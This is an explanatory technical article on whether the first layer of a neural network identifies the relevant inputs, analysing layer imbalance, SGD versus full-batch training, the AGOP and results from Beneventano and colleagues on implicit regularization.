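# Does the first layer of a neural network identify the inputs that matter?

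## What it means for a first layer to identify the relevant inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes a prediction from a list of numbers, the input, in a series of steps called layers. The input might be the pixel values of an image or the entries in one row of a table. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of examples. The target function is the rule behind the correct answers in those examples.

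Many targets depend on only part of the input. A table may have a hundred columns of which five matter, or the answer may depend only on the sum of a few entries. A network that has learned such a target gives the same output whatever values the rest of the input takes. It can do this in its first layer, by putting no weight on the irrelevant inputs. It can also give them weight there and cancel their effect in later layers, in which case the first-layer weights don't reveal which inputs matter. How well the network fits the data does not determine which of these happens. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) found that it depended on the number of examples used per training step, even among networks with similar errors. Like theirs, most of the evidence on this question comes from small fully connected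 networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer.

### Weights, row space and null space

Let the input x consist of d numbers. The first layer holds a matrix W1 with one row for each of its units and one column for each input. Row i lists the weights with which unit i adds up the inputs, and column j lists the weights that all the units put on input j. If h stands for everything that happens afterwards, the whole network is

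f(x) = h(W1 x).

In most networks, h begins with a nonlinear function applied to each unit. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear network has no such function, so its layers together are equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Linear networks are too simple for most uses, but they are tractable to analyze mathematically, and much of the theory starts with them.

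W1 splits the input space into two perpendicular subspaces, its null space and its row space, and every input is the sum of one vector from each. The null space contains every vector v with W1 v = 0, so moving the input along v doesn't change the first layer's output. The row space contains every linear combination of W1's rows. For example, if there are two inputs and W1 has the single row (1, 1), the row space is the line along (1, 1) and the null space is the line along (1, −1), because raising x1 by one and lowering x2 by one leaves their sum unchanged.

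The same terms apply to targets. In a multi-index model, the target has the form g(Ux), where U is a matrix that maps the d inputs to r numbers, and r is usually much smaller than d. When r = 1, it is a single-index model. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, take the smallest r that works, because a larger U could contain useless rows. The row space of this smallest U is the relevant subspace, and moving the input perpendicular to this subspace never changes the output. Equivalently, the function's gradient (the vector of its slopes in each input) lies in the relevant subspace at every point. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) list this condition, which is often easier to use, in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*.

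A method that finds this subspace can need far fewer examples. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, cite the best achievable rates. For a target with smoothness s and d inputs, the squared error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−2s/(2s+d)) in general, but as n^(−2s/(2s+r)) for a method that adapts to r relevant directions. With s = 2 and twenty inputs, halving the error requires 64 times as many examples in general, but only about 2.4 times as many if one direction matters. But a method can achieve the better rate even if the subspace is not visible in any particular matrix, so good predictions from few examples do not prove that the subspace can be read from W1.

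### How training moves the weights

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures the error, often as the squared difference between prediction and correct answer, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives its slope in each of them, and a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Write θ for all the weights together and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Full-batch gradient descent repeats the update

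θ_new = θ − η × (average gradient over all n examples).

Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages the gradient over a small sample of the data, called a batch, that changes at each step. In the usual version, each example is used once before any is used again. The gradient from one batch differs from the full average, so the weights follow a more jagged path than in full-batch training.

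Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each update then also subtracts ηλθ, the same fraction of every weight. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that fraction is one thousandth, so a weight with zero gradient from the data loss halves in about 700 steps.

Adjacent layers are balanced when W2^T W2 = W1 W1^T, where T denotes the transpose. Equality on the diagonal means that the squared weights leaving each hidden unit have the same sum as the squared weights entering it. Equality off the diagonal means that any two hidden units are as similar in their outgoing weights as in their incoming ones. Random starting weights almost never meet the condition exactly. Tansley and colleagues recall a known result that, in linear networks trained in vanishingly small steps without weight decay, the difference between W2^T W2 and W1 W1^T stays constant throughout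 training, so layers that start unbalanced remain unbalanced.

The loss depends on the weights only through f. If two settings of the weights produce the same f, they fit the data equally well, and any preference between them has to come from the starting point, the path of the updates or an added penalty.

### What the architecture guarantees

One relation between W1 and f holds whatever the training. If v lies in the null space of W1, then

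f(x + v) = h(W1 x + W1 v) = h(W1 x) = f(x),

so f cannot vary along v. The chain rule gives the same result from the other side. The gradient of f at x is W1^T times the gradient of h, which is a weighted sum of the rows of W1. Every gradient of f therefore lies in the row space, and so does the relevant subspace of f, which the gradients span. The argument needs only that the input enters the network through W1 x. It covers any depth and any later layers, and it fails if a connection carries the raw input past the first layer.

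Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version for individual inputs. They consider all networks with smooth activation functions and weights in a bounded range that reproduce the target exactly. They show that there is a constant c0 greater than zero such that, in every one of these networks, the column of W1 for each relevant input has length at least c0. Without such a bound, some network in the set would have a zero column for a relevant input and still reproduce a target that depends on that input, which is impossible. The proof doesn't give a value for c0, so it doesn't provide a threshold for telling relevant columns from irrelevant ones.

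For irrelevant inputs, Dinh and Ho show only that the columns can be zero. Since f does not depend on these inputs, they can be fixed at zero, which has the same effect as setting their columns to zero. Every network that computes f exactly therefore has a counterpart that computes the same function with zero columns for the irrelevant inputs. Fitting the data does not ensure that training finds this counterpart, so Dinh and Ho add a penalty on the length of each column.

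### The same function from a different first layer

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the gap. Let the rows of W1 be (1, 1) and (1, −1), let the network be linear, and let both output weights be 1/2. The hidden units compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the output is

f(x) = ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2) = x1.

The second input, x2, has no influence on the result. Yet the first-layer Gram matrix W1^T W1, which measures how strongly the first layer weighs each input direction, is 2I, so both inputs and every direction between them get equal weight. W1 alone therefore gives no reason to think that x1 matters more than x2.

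Linearity is not essential. Four ReLU units with the rows (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and with output weights 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, also compute x1 exactly, and their Gram matrix is 4I. But cancellation seems to require spare units. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) recounts a 1992 theorem by Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer and the S-shaped tanh activation. If two such networks are irreducible, roughly meaning that neither has a unit to spare, they compute the same function only if one turns into the other by reordering hidden units and flipping their signs. Neither operation can turn a zero column into a non-zero one. An irreducible tanh network that does not respond to an input must therefore have a zero column for it, because otherwise setting that column to zero would give a network that computes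 the same function, contradicting the theorem. This is only limited reassurance, since people usually train networks with many more units than the target requires.

### Containment, alignment and exclusion

Saying that a first layer "identifies" the relevant inputs can mean at least three things. Containment means the row space of W1 includes the relevant subspace. Alignment means the strongest directions of W1, those along which it stretches the input most, lie close to the relevant subspace. Exclusion means the weights on irrelevant directions are zero or nearly zero. The four linear networks below all compute f(x) = x1, and each has a diagonal Gram matrix.

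| Rows of W1 | Output weights | Diagonal of W1^T W1 | Containment | Alignment | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 2 | yes | no | no |
| (1, 3), (1, −3) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 18 | yes | no | no |
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | 1/3, 0 | 9, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 0 | yes | yes | yes |

In the network with rows (1, 3) and (1, −3), the Gram matrix gives the irrelevant input nine times the weight of the relevant one. Large first-layer weights therefore do not prove that an input is relevant, even when the network computes its target perfectly. The sum of squared weights differs between some of these networks. It is 4.5 for the network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 2.5 for the one with two rows (1, 0). Weight decay therefore favours the network that ignores the irrelevant input, although it fits the data no better.

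Containment is the weakest of the three claims and is often trivially true. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and W1 has full rank, the row space of W1 is the entire input space and contains every subspace. Random starting weights have full rank with probability one, so a network this wide satisfies containment before training. Layers this wide are common. In experiments on 121 tabular datasets, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used 1,024 units per layer for inputs with about 29 entries on average. Containment is more informative when the layer is narrow. For one of their image classifiers, the same researchers used 64 units on 27,648 input values, so that network can respond to at most 64 directions.

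Exclusion is the most useful property for someone interpreting the weights. If it holds exactly, the row space of the first-layer weights lies within the relevant subspace. For the function the network computes, the row space also always contains the relevant subspace, so the two are equal. Alignment falls between containment and exclusion. It ranks directions correctly by relevance but doesn't provide a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant ones.

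### How to measure the claims

The most direct test of exclusion is the norm of the irrelevant columns of W1, the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Beneventano and colleagues track this norm during training. The test requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant, so it suits experiments with a constructed target. In a linear or ReLU network, halving W1 and any first-layer bias terms (constants added before the activation) while doubling the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged. A small norm may therefore reflect only the scale of W1, so it is more informative to compare it with the norm of the relevant columns. With fifteen inputs, ten of them irrelevant, about two thirds of the sum of squared weights would fall in the irrelevant columns if the weights were purely random.

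The usual measure of alignment between two subspaces is the largest principal angle, which is the largest angle that any direction in one subspace makes with the other subspace. Parkinson and colleagues compute it as the arcsine of the largest singular value of the difference between the two projection matrices. The angle is zero degrees when the subspaces coincide and 90 degrees when one of them contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other. Two random lines in fifteen dimensions are usually more than 70 degrees apart.

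The measure compares a relevant subspace of dimension r with the r strongest directions of W1 and ignores the rest. Parkinson and colleagues, who apply it to gradients rather than weights, warn that this cutoff can overstate the agreement when many of the remaining directions have strengths far from zero. The network with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has an angle of zero even though it puts weight on x2. With rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the measure is not well defined, because all directions are equally strong and there is no strongest one to choose.

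The singular values of W1 are the factors by which it stretches the input along its principal directions, and their squares are the eigenvalues of W1^T W1. A sharp drop after the r-th value suggests that the layer uses r directions, while a slow decline suggests that it does not separate relevant directions from irrelevant ones. Singular values alone cannot show whether the r directions are the right ones, so they should be considered together with the angle.

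### The average gradient outer product

All these measures look at W1 and leave out what the later layers do with its output. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, takes in the whole network. One computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input at each of the N data points, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to get a d-by-d matrix, and averages:

AGOP = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)^T.

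For any direction z of unit length, z^T AGOP z is the average squared slope of f along z. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which small changes to the input change the output a lot. If the average is taken over the full distribution of inputs instead of a sample, an eigenvalue of zero means that f is constant along its eigenvector. Bruna and Hsu show that the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues then span exactly the relevant subspace, under mild conditions on the distribution.

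For the network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The AGOP therefore has a one in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, which picks out x1, while the Gram matrix 2I weights both inputs equally. By the chain rule, ∇f = W1^T ∇h, so the AGOP equals W1^T M W1, where M is the average outer product of the gradients of h. The Gram matrix is the same expression without M. In this network every entry of M is 1/4, so M keeps the sum of the two hidden units, in which x2 cancels, and discards their difference. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes W1^T W1 proportional to the AGOP, a relation that holds exactly in balanced linear networks if the AGOP is raised to a suitable power.

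### Relevant coordinates and relevant directions

"The inputs that matter" is itself ambiguous. The support of a function is the set of individual coordinates on which it depends, and the relevant subspace can be smaller than the space that these coordinates span. Beneventano and colleagues use a task that shows the difference well, with fifteen inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and the target

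y = sin(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5).

Five coordinates are relevant because changing any one of them changes the sum. They matter only through the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), since raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The AGOP of this target, averaged over the input distribution, has entries of almost exactly 0.5 throughout the five-by-five block of the relevant coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Its non-zero diagonal entries identify the five coordinates, and the eigenvector for its only non-zero eigenvalue, about 2.5, gives the direction.

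Exclusion has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the ten irrelevant columns of W1 vanish, so the layer has found the support, but the rank of W1 may still be as high as five. In the strong form, the layer also finds the relevant subspace, which requires the five remaining columns to be equal and reduces the rank to one. Column norms can show whether the layer has found the support, but not whether it has found the subspace. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Beneventano and colleagues define the number of relevant features as the rank of the average of yx^T. For a target with a single output, that matrix has one row, so its rank is at most one, yet the support in their experiments consists of all five coordinates.

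The relevant subspace also depends on which inputs can occur. Suppose that x1 and x2 take only the values 1 and −1, and the target is their product. The sum determines the product, which is 1 when the sum is 2 or −2 and −1 when the sum is 0. The difference also determines it. Two different lines are therefore each sufficient, and there is no single smallest subspace. Bruna and Hsu rule out such cases with conditions on the distribution, for instance that the possible inputs form an open convex set. For inputs limited to 1 and −1, it is safer to use the support, the set of coordinates the target depends on, which here contains both coordinates.

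### The target and the learned function

The architecture's guarantees apply only to f, the function the network computes. The target may be a different function that agrees with f on the training examples. Parkinson and colleagues construct a case with three examples. One lies at the origin and has the value 0. The other two lie at (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ), for some angle φ below 30 degrees, and have the value 1. The target |x1|/cos φ fits all three and depends on x1 alone. But of the ReLU networks with one hidden layer that fit the three examples, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (excluding biases) depends on both inputs. It has two units, whose weight vectors point toward the two outer examples. With φ = 20 degrees, the target is 0 at (0, 1), while the network outputs 0.68.

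The first layer of this network puts weight on x2, and the network's output does change with x2, but it would be a mistake to infer from the weights that the target does too. More examples would remove this discrepancy here, but more data of the same kind does not help when an irrelevant feature accompanies the relevant one throughout the dataset. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces and found that its first layer gave most weight to the eyes. When they replaced the eyes in the test photographs, the network lost far more accuracy than when they replaced the lips.

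## A model with two weights: why full-batch training stops and mini-batch training goes on

A network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity is enough to show how the training method affects the first layer's weight on an irrelevant input. It computes

f(x) = abx,

where a is the first-layer weight and b the second-layer weight. W1 is then the single number a, the first-layer Gram matrix is a², and exclusion means that a is zero or close to it.

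Beneventano and colleagues use this model to illustrate the effect of mini-batches. Their first dataset has two examples, (1, −1) and (1, 1). The inputs are the same but the correct answers differ, so x is useless for predicting y, and the best prediction is zero, halfway between the answers. If the loss is half the squared error, its average over the two examples is ½(a²b² + 1), which is smallest whenever ab = 0. The solutions form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0. All of them compute f(x) = 0, but only the solutions with a = 0 show in the first layer that the input is irrelevant.

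### What one update does

Let r = abx − y be the residual, the prediction minus the correct answer, and let g be the average of r times x over the batch. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is bg in a and ag in b, so one update gives

a_new = a − ηbg and b_new = b − ηag.

Squaring both and subtracting makes the terms in 2ηabg cancel, which leaves

a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

The difference a² − b² is the imbalance between the layers. Each update multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²g², for any batch. The imbalance therefore shrinks when 0 < η|g| < √2 and stays the same when g is zero. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) derives a version of this identity for chains of single weights. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) uses it to work out which solution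 full-batch training reaches.

Points with the same imbalance lie on a hyperbola in the plane of a and b. An update moves the weights along the tangent to that curve, so they end slightly off it, on a hyperbola with less imbalance. The sign of g does not matter because g is squared in the identity. So two updates in opposite directions both reduce the imbalance, even when together they return the product ab almost to its old value.

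The effect depends on steps of finite size. Halving η cuts the decrease in imbalance per step to a quarter and doubles the number of steps needed to make the same progress, so the total decrease is halved. In gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the imbalance stays constant, which matches the known result for linear networks.

### Full-batch training stops when the average gradient vanishes

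In full-batch training on these two examples, the labels −1 and 1 cancel in the average and g = ab. Suppose training starts from a = 1 and b = 0.5, with an imbalance of 0.75. With very small steps, the imbalance is still 0.75 at the end, when ab = 0, so b must be 0 and a must be √0.75, or about 0.87. The network's output no longer depends on the input, but only because the second layer's weight, b, is 0. The first layer still gives the input a weight close to its starting value.

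Even with a larger step size of η = 0.1, a ends at 0.86 and the imbalance falls by only 1.3 percent. It falls so little because b shrinks by about 7 or 8 percent per step near the end, so g² shrinks geometrically and its sum over all steps is finite. For small η, the fraction of the imbalance lost over all of training is about ηb²/2, where b is its starting value. Training for longer cannot help, since by then every update is practically zero. (The numerical results for particular starting weights and step sizes in these examples are calculated directly from the update rules, not taken from published experiments.)

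Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 1 reverses the outcome. The weight a goes to zero, b ends near 0.87, and the first layer excludes the input. The two runs have the same data, the same loss at every step and the same final function. They differ only in their starting weights, and in each run the weight that starts smaller goes to zero. If both starting weights are drawn from the same random distribution, the first layer excludes the input in half of all runs.

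A very large learning rate can keep full-batch training moving. Near b = 0, each update multiplies b by 1 − ηa², so b grows in magnitude if a² is above 2/η. The resulting swings in b reduce a. Beneventano and Woodworth recount a result by Ahn and colleagues for a related class of losses: training brings the imbalance down to about 2/η if it starts above that level and leaves it roughly unchanged otherwise. With η = 0.1, that level is 20, far above the imbalance of 0.75 in this example.

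### Mini-batch training keeps moving

With a batch size of one, g = ab − y, where y is the label of the current example. Even at a solution, where ab = 0, g is 1 or −1. The average of g over the dataset is zero, but the imbalance depends on g², whose average is 1.

Two updates with η = 0.1 show how the weights change from a = 0.866 and b = 0, where full-batch training would stop.

1. The example (1, 1) has a residual of −1. The update leaves a unchanged, because the slope in a is proportional to b, and raises b to 0.087.
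2. The example (1, −1) now has a residual of 1.075. Since b is no longer zero, the update lowers a to 0.857. It also brings b back to −0.006.

After one pass through the data, b has barely changed and a has shrunk by about 1 percent. Noise in the labels pushes b away from zero, and the gradient can change a while b is nonzero.

Beneventano and colleagues state that SGD ends at a = b = 0 in this example and cite earlier theorems for the proof. The imbalance identity shows only that a² and b² become equal. But adding and subtracting the two update rules shows that each step multiplies a + b by 1 − ηg and a − b by 1 + ηg. Near a solution, one pass through both examples therefore multiplies each of these by about (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η². The sum and difference shrink towards zero, so both weights do too.

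With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.99, so it falls a hundredfold in about 460 steps, or slightly fewer because small fluctuations in ab add to g². By then a has fallen to roughly 0.09. Full-batch training would fit the data equally well in fewer than 100 steps. Stopping SGD as soon as the loss levelled off would therefore leave most of the original weight in the first layer.

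### The effect of batch size and learning rate

With larger batches, g averages over several labels and fluctuates less. If the label noise has variance σ² and a batch holds B examples drawn independently, the variance of g near a solution is σ²/B when x = 1. The imbalance then decays at a rate of about η²σ²/B per step. A dataset of two examples is too small to compare batch sizes fairly, because a batch with both examples is the full dataset and has no noise. In a larger dataset with the same noise, training with batches of ten examples drawn with replacement would take about 4,600 steps to achieve the same hundredfold reduction.

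Each of those steps also processes ten times as many examples, so the total rises from 460 examples to 46,000. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size restores the rate per example, if training remains stable. A run with batches of ten and a higher learning rate may therefore clear the first layer as thoroughly as a run with single examples, which is one reason a statement about batch size alone can mislead.

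Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the same dependence for a much wider class of losses. They assume that multiplying one weight by a positive constant and dividing the other by it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. They find that the imbalance decays at a rate of η/B times the variance of the loss's slope in the product ab. This rate is per unit of training time, defined as steps times η, so it agrees with η²σ²/B per step. Their derivation approximates SGD with a continuous random process, which is accurate for small learning rates, whereas the two-weight identity holds for steps of any size.

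The form of the noise also matters. Ziyin and colleagues compared three kinds of training on a similar model. The imbalance stayed constant in full-batch training, decayed to zero under SGD, and drifted further and further from its starting value when they instead added independent random noise to the weights. Mini-batch noise reduces the imbalance because it moves a and b together, in proportions set by the gradient. Independent noise in the two weights has no tendency to reduce it.

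### Varied inputs with clean labels are not enough

The second dataset of Beneventano and colleagues has the examples (1, 0) and (3, 0). Both labels are zero, so there is no label noise, but the inputs differ in size. The residual is abx, and g is ab for the first example, 9ab for the second and 5ab for the full dataset.

Suppose that a is larger than b. A full-batch step multiplies b by 1 − 5ηa², while an SGD step multiplies it by either 1 − ηa² or 1 − 9ηa². If a barely changes between steps, the factors for two steps are

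- full batch: (1 − 5ηa²)² = 1 − 10ηa² + 25η²a⁴
- SGD using each example once: (1 − ηa²)(1 − 9ηa²) = 1 − 10ηa² + 9η²a⁴.

The SGD factor is smaller, so b shrinks faster. With η = 0.05 and a = 1, two steps leave 56 percent of b in full-batch training and 52 percent under SGD.

This gain in expectation requires sampling without replacement, the usual version of SGD. If the algorithm instead draws each example independently, two steps can use the same example twice. The four equally likely sequences give factors of (1 − ηa²)², (1 − 9ηa²)² and, in two cases, (1 − ηa²)(1 − 9ηa²). Their average is (1 − 5ηa²)², the full-batch value. A typical run with replacement still shrinks b about as fast as one without, because over many steps each example comes up about half the time. The average stays high because a few runs draw the small input too often.

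The faster shrinkage helps the first layer very little. Here b is the weight that shrinks quickly, and once it is zero, the residual is zero for every example in every batch. Then g is also zero and the imbalance stops changing, just as in full-batch training. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.5 with η = 0.05, full-batch training ends at a = 0.85 and SGD at about a = 0.84. More generally, Ginsburg says that the layers may stay unbalanced if the loss vanishes too fast.

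SGD can clear the first layer only if residuals persist after the average loss has stopped falling. In the dataset with labels −1 and 1, they persist because no function can output both labels for the same input. If all the inputs differ, however, a large network can memorize a fixed set of noisy labels, and its residuals then vanish as they would with clean data. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, avoids this by drawing new label noise at every step, and stresses that this noise remains when the model fits the underlying target, while ordinary mini-batch noise can disappear.

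### Inputs that do matter

The same process would not help identify relevant inputs if it erased their weights too. Hofmann studies the model with a target product of 1 instead of 0. For small noise and learning rates below 1, he finds that the imbalance decays at a rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) per step, and his simulations at four noise levels closely match this formula. The weights approach |a| = |b| = 1 instead of vanishing, because training on the new labels keeps ab near 1.

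Once the layers are balanced, a² = |ab|, so the squared first-layer weight equals the absolute slope of the whole network. At that point, a gives the same information about relevance as f.

Too much noise can erase a weak signal, though. Ziyin and colleagues show that, with the squared error as the loss, both weights go to zero with probability one if η/B exceeds the mean of xy divided by the variance of xy. Using half the squared error doubles this threshold. Suppose x is always 1, and 52 percent of the labels are 1 and the rest −1. The best prediction is 0.04, and full-batch training finds it. For SGD with single examples and half the squared error, the threshold is about 0.08, so at η = 0.1 both weights slowly decay to zero. If 55 percent of the labels are 1, the threshold is about 0.2 and the weights do not decay to zero. A first-layer weight of zero may therefore mean that the input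 is irrelevant, or that its signal was too weak for the noise level of the training.

Larger networks follow the two-weight model only in part. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on noisy data and found that the sizes of its two layers became approximately but not exactly equal. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that, in linear networks with two and four layers, SGD made unbalanced layers more balanced but never as balanced as layers that started out balanced. The measure divides the imbalance by the overall size of the weights, and most of the improvement came from growth in that size.

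## Linear networks and a regression task with five relevant inputs out of fifteen

The two-weight model has only one input, so it cannot be used to compare how a network treats relevant and irrelevant inputs. Beneventano and colleagues extend the argument to linear networks with many inputs and test it on a regression task in which five of fifteen inputs determine the answer. Most of their theorems cover only linear or diagonal networks. For ReLU networks trained without weight decay, they report experiments and explain why the proof fails.

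### Relevance as correlation

In the theorems, an input direction v is irrelevant if E[yx^T]v = 0, which means that the target y times the component of the input x along v averages to zero over the dataset. An input can be irrelevant by this definition and still determine the target. For example, if y = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, yx averages to zero. The definition makes sense for a linear network, because no multiple of x predicts x² better than always predicting zero.

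The theory also assumes that relevant directions are uncorrelated with irrelevant ones. This assumption fails if, for example, x1 alone determines y but x2 tends to rise with x1. Then x2 correlates with y too.

### One step on an irrelevant weight

Write W̃ for the product of all layers after the first, so that a linear network computes f(x) = W̃W1x. Let w be the column of W1 for an irrelevant input x_j that is uncorrelated with the others. One step of full-batch gradient descent on half the squared error gives

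w_new = w − η E[x_j²] W̃^T W̃ w.

The target drops out of this formula because the average of yx_j is zero, and the other inputs drop out because they are uncorrelated with x_j. The matrix W̃^T W̃ has no negative eigenvalues, so if the learning rate is small enough for stable training, the step either shortens w or leaves it unchanged.

Theorem 1 puts this in terms of individual weights, in coordinates that make W̃^T W̃ diagonal. With a batch size of B, one step multiplies an irrelevant first-layer weight by

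- full batch: 1 − ηa E[x_j²]
- mini-batch SGD, on average: 1 − ηa E[x_j²] − (η²/2B) a²c².

Here a, the corresponding diagonal entry of W̃^T W̃, measures how strongly the later layers use that combination of hidden units. The constant c² depends on the fourth moment of the input and is roughly the variance of x_j² across examples.

The extra term in the SGD formula is the gain from using each example once per pass, which the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (3, 0) already showed. It is proportional to the variance of the batch average of x_j², so it falls as 1/B. (A version of the formula in the appendix has B² in the denominator, but the accompanying proof supports B.)

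This gain is small. For a standard normal input, E[x_j²] is 1 and the variance of x_j² is 2. With η = 0.1, a = 1 and B = 10, the full-batch term is 0.1 and the extra term is 0.001, so SGD shrinks the weight only about 1 percent faster. Both terms are also zero when a is zero. Theorem 1 therefore explains why SGD can be faster, but not why it keeps shrinking the weight after full-batch training has stopped doing so.

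If the network has one output, W̃ is a single row, and W̃w is the network's overall coefficient on x_j. Full-batch training changes the column w only in the direction of W̃^T, by an amount proportional to this coefficient, so the column stops changing once the coefficient reaches zero. With fifteen hidden units, the column has fifteen entries, but only one weighted sum of them has to be zero for the network to ignore x_j. The column can otherwise stay close to its random starting values.

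### Which layer drops the input

Proposition 1 deals with diagonal networks, in which each unit connects to only one unit in the next layer. Each input x_j has its own chain of weights, one per layer, and the network multiplies x_j by their product. If x_j is irrelevant, this product must go to zero, which requires only one of the weights to go to zero.

In full-batch training, each step multiplies a weight in the chain by 1 − ηE[x_j²]P², where P is the product of the other weights. The smallest weight has the largest P, so it reaches zero first, after which the others stop changing, as in the two-weight model. If all layers draw their starting weights from the same distribution, the smallest weight is equally likely to be in any layer, so a network with L layers drops a given irrelevant input in its first layer with probability 1/L.

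The probability that the first layer drops all d − r irrelevant inputs is L^−(d−r). With three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, it is 1/3^10, or about 1 in 59,000. Beneventano and colleagues state the formula as an upper bound that also covers diagonal ReLU networks, where a unit that never activates can block an input without any weight reaching zero. In the three-layer example, the first layer drops a third of the irrelevant inputs on average, and it drops none in only about 2 percent of runs. Someone reading the weights would usually see a few empty columns and might wrongly conclude that all the other inputs matter.

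### Fitting, then drifting

Beneventano and colleagues divide SGD training into two phases. The first lasts a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate η. In this phase, the loss falls and the network learns to ignore the irrelevant inputs. In the second phase, the loss has levelled off, but the weights keep oscillating around the set of best solutions and slowly drift along it. Full-batch training has no second phase unless its learning rate is large enough to make it unstable.

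Proposition 2 gives conditions under which this drift drives the first-layer weight on an input x_j toward zero in a diagonal linear network. The average of yx_j must be zero, and the average of y²x_j², written R², must be positive. R² is positive if the labels are noisy or if the target has a nonlinear part that the network cannot fit. The updates then continue indefinitely, as they do with the labels −1 and 1 in the two-weight model. With two layers, this takes about B/(η²R²) steps, times a logarithmic factor. For η = 0.1, B = 10 and R = 1, that is 1,000 steps times the factor, consistent with the decay rate in the two-weight model.

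Theorem 2 extends the claim to deeper networks, but its formula contains an error. It gives the number of steps needed to remove the i-th smallest weight in a chain as proportional to η^(2^(i−1)), which would mean that a smaller learning rate makes the drift faster. The proof and the two-layer result both have this quantity in the denominator, so the printed formula gives the rate of decay instead of the time. With η = 0.1, and ignoring the other factors, the corrected formula gives 10 steps for the smallest weight, 100 for the second smallest and 10,000 for the third. The general formula in Proposition 2 has a similar problem. For two layers it gives a time proportional to 1/η⁴, while the text below it and the proof give 1/η². As of August 2025, Beneventano and colleagues had posted only the original version of 17 June 2024, so these errors remained.

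Beneventano (2024), in the recorded talk *Towards Understanding the Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, describes the weights in a chain going to zero one after another until none is left. A more serious problem with this description is that the update rule contradicts it for chains of three or more weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of all the others. Once two weights are zero, every such product contains a zero, so no batch can move any of the weights again.

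A general result on label noise leads to the same conclusion. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) recounts earlier proofs that SGD with label noise, once it has fitted the data, moves towards solutions where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a small trace. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in the individual weights. In a chain of three weights whose smallest is already zero, the trace is proportional to the squared product of the other two. It is smallest when one of those two is also zero, so minimizing it does not require the remaining weight to shrink to zero.

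The table shows the final values of three weights for an irrelevant input in the limit of small learning rates. These values follow from the update rule, not from an experiment.

| Starting weights in layers 1, 2, 3 | After full-batch training | After SGD with label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.46, 0.98 | 0, 0, 0.87 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 1 | 0.46, 0, 0.98 | 0, 0, 0.87 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.98, 0.46, 0 | 0.87, 0, 0 |

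SGD therefore clears the first-layer weight if it starts as one of the two smallest in its chain, which has probability two thirds in a three-layer network. The chance of clearing all ten irrelevant inputs is about 1 in 58. This is far higher than 1 in 59,000 but well below the near certainty stated in Proposition 2 for networks of any depth.

### Why full connections help

Diagonal networks are a poor guide to fully connected ones, because each input in a diagonal network has its own later weights, which can vanish along with the input's contribution. In a fully connected network, all inputs share the later layers, and the relevant inputs keep those layers from vanishing.

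The trace of the Hessian makes the difference clear. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, output weights v and d independent inputs with mean zero and variance one. For half the squared error, the trace is

d × (sum of squared entries of v) + (sum of squared entries of W1).

If a linear network fits the target, the column w of W1 for any irrelevant input satisfies v^T w = 0. Replacing w with zeros leaves the function unchanged and reduces the trace by the sum of the squared entries of w, so a solution with the smallest possible trace has columns of zeros for all irrelevant inputs. For example, a linear network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights of 1/2 has a trace of 5. Replacing the second column with zeros makes both rows (1, 0) and reduces the trace to 3 without changing the function.

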